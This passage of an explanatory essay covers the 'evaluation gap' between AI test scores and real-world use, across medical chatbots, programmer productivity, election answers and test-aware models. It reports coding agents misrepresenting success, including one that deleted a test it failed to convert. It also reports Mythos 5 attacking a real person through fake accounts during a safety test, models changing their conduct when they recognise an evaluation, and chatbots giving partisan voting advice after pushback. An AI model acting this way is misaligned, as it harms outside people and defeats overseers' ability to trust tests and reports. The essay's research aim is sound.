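The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

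Ordinary tests didn't predict these failures. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 questions from a medical exam benchmark that covered the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. Language models playing patients weren't a good substitute for the participants either, because they got better results than real people and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

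The study's results may not apply to current chatbots, since all three models date from 2024. A newer model might ask more questions and give fewer wrong suggestions, which would reduce both losses. People with real symptoms might also describe them better than someone working from a written scenario, or might be too frightened to do it well.

Two newer randomised trials gave the model to clinicians instead of patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covers 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This doesn't establish a benefit, though failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a useful one. It found no sign of harm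 from the AI.

The other trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, had a better result. Assessments by cardiologists working with a model called AMIE had fewer errors overall, and reviewers preferred them more often. But 6.5% of the model's own responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, statements with no basis in the patient's records. The cardiologists usually noticed these, but a patient might not.

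Evidence about the public is still limited. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice on symptoms relied largely on what people said they would do.

### Programmers with and without AI

Programmers are expert users who can run code to see whether it works. Even so, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in a trial from February to June 2025, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 40%.

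The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed, wrongly, that it had cut their time by 20%. Users' own reports are therefore weak evidence that a model helps them.

The models' test scores could still be accurate despite the slowdown. A coding test usually checks whether a program works, while METR measured how long an expert took to finish a job in familiar code. That time included writing instructions for the model and correcting its work, which a test of the model alone doesn't count.

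In August 2025 METR started a new trial with more developers and newer tools, but by February 2026 it considered the results unreliable because more and more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Refusals like these can make AI seem less useful even as it becomes more useful. Suppose AI saves five developers 40% of their time and another five nothing, an average of 20%. If four of the first five refuse to take part, the average among the remaining six is less than 7%.

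*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the new data, estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, and 25% for the developer who gained most. According to the blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

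A program that checks code is a safeguard only if the coding agent can't change the checks. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert.

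### Election answers and the version that people use

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US elections of November 2026. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The rate varied widely between chatbots. Claude was wrong or outdated in one of three answers, Microsoft's Copilot in one of four, and ChatGPT in one of ten.

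Anthropic objected that part of the test used an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send questions to a model without going through the company's website, and said that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. A consumer product can add instructions, web searches and safety checks to the model, so its answers may differ from those given through an API. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found similar results. If that is right, the interface doesn't explain Claude's high error rate. But the comparison was an internal study, and neither side's account shows how the other chatbots' answers differ between their APIs and websites.

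A test that asks only single questions can also miss how a chatbot behaves later in a conversation. NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all five refused at first. After one or two more messages, including one in which the user claimed to be in a hurry, four of them listed candidates who matched the user's political views.

Election answers have probably improved since 2024, when experts and election officials judged more than half of the answers from five models to be inaccurate. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* cites Llama 2's answer that Californians could vote by text message, which isn't legal anywhere in the US. The 2024 test also used APIs, but with different questions, models and judges, so the fall from over 50% to about 14% is only a rough guide to the improvement.

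NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. One researcher said that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three quarters of a class did as well with an ordinary search engine. The comparison is useful because people who stop using a chatbot will look elsewhere for answers, and other sources make mistakes too.

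### The evaluation gap

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the difference between what tests predict and what happens in use the "evaluation gap". More than a hundred experts prepared the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations supported it. As *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* explains, the report's concern is that current methods of testing AI often fail to predict real-world performance. So the gap can hide dangers as well as make a model look more useful than it is.

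The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, also states that some failures, such as hallucinations, have become less common, but that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to match. An X-ray classifier can't do this, because it has no information about whether anyone is testing it.

### When a model recognises the test

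In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AISI, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, an attempt to slip malicious code into software that other people use. It targeted a real person who had nothing to do with the test and created fake accounts to pressure them to accept the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

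In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often models would do something similar. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Two of Anthropic's more recent models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0% of runs.

This looks like a large improvement, but the researchers can't tell how much of it would carry over to real use. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included written reasoning that the task might be a test of its conduct. Such reasoning was far more common in the more recent Anthropic models, which may have become safer or just better at recognising this kind of test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results from its tools as fabricated. It might have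 behaved differently if it had taken the targets to be real.

In the original incident, Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated a real person as part of a test, describing the person it attacked as simulated. The researchers replayed the incident without internet access and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real and unrelated to the test. The model continued the attack every time. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when asked directly, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. A test made up of such questions would have given a much better impression of the model than its actions did.

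Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in comparable cases from real use. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning it comes across during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

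A likely reason is that the models often misjudged the test's aim. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when it identified the aim as resisting malicious hidden instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick and ignored it. In a further experiment, telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong aim changed the results substantially. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

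This could also explain a result that seems to contradict it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding an opening line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added line revealed part of the test's aim, to measure behaviour, as well as the fact that it was a test. The experiment was small and quick, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

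Models are recognizing tests more often. Anthropic found in an internal analysis that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much, which anyone correcting the scores would need to know.

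As with the rebuilt ImageNet test, a score can be wrong about the level of performance and still be a fair guide to which model is better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in real use, though six models are too few to establish a general rule.

OpenAI also makes tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking anonymised conversations with an earlier model and having a new model continue them. The new model therefore gets the questions people really ask, in the same mix. For agents, however, another model has to imitate the results of tools, and inconsistencies in these can reveal that the setting is artificial. Real users might also respond differently to the new model, as the medical study suggests. OpenAI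 acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't use this evidence to check a company's claims, because the conversations are private.
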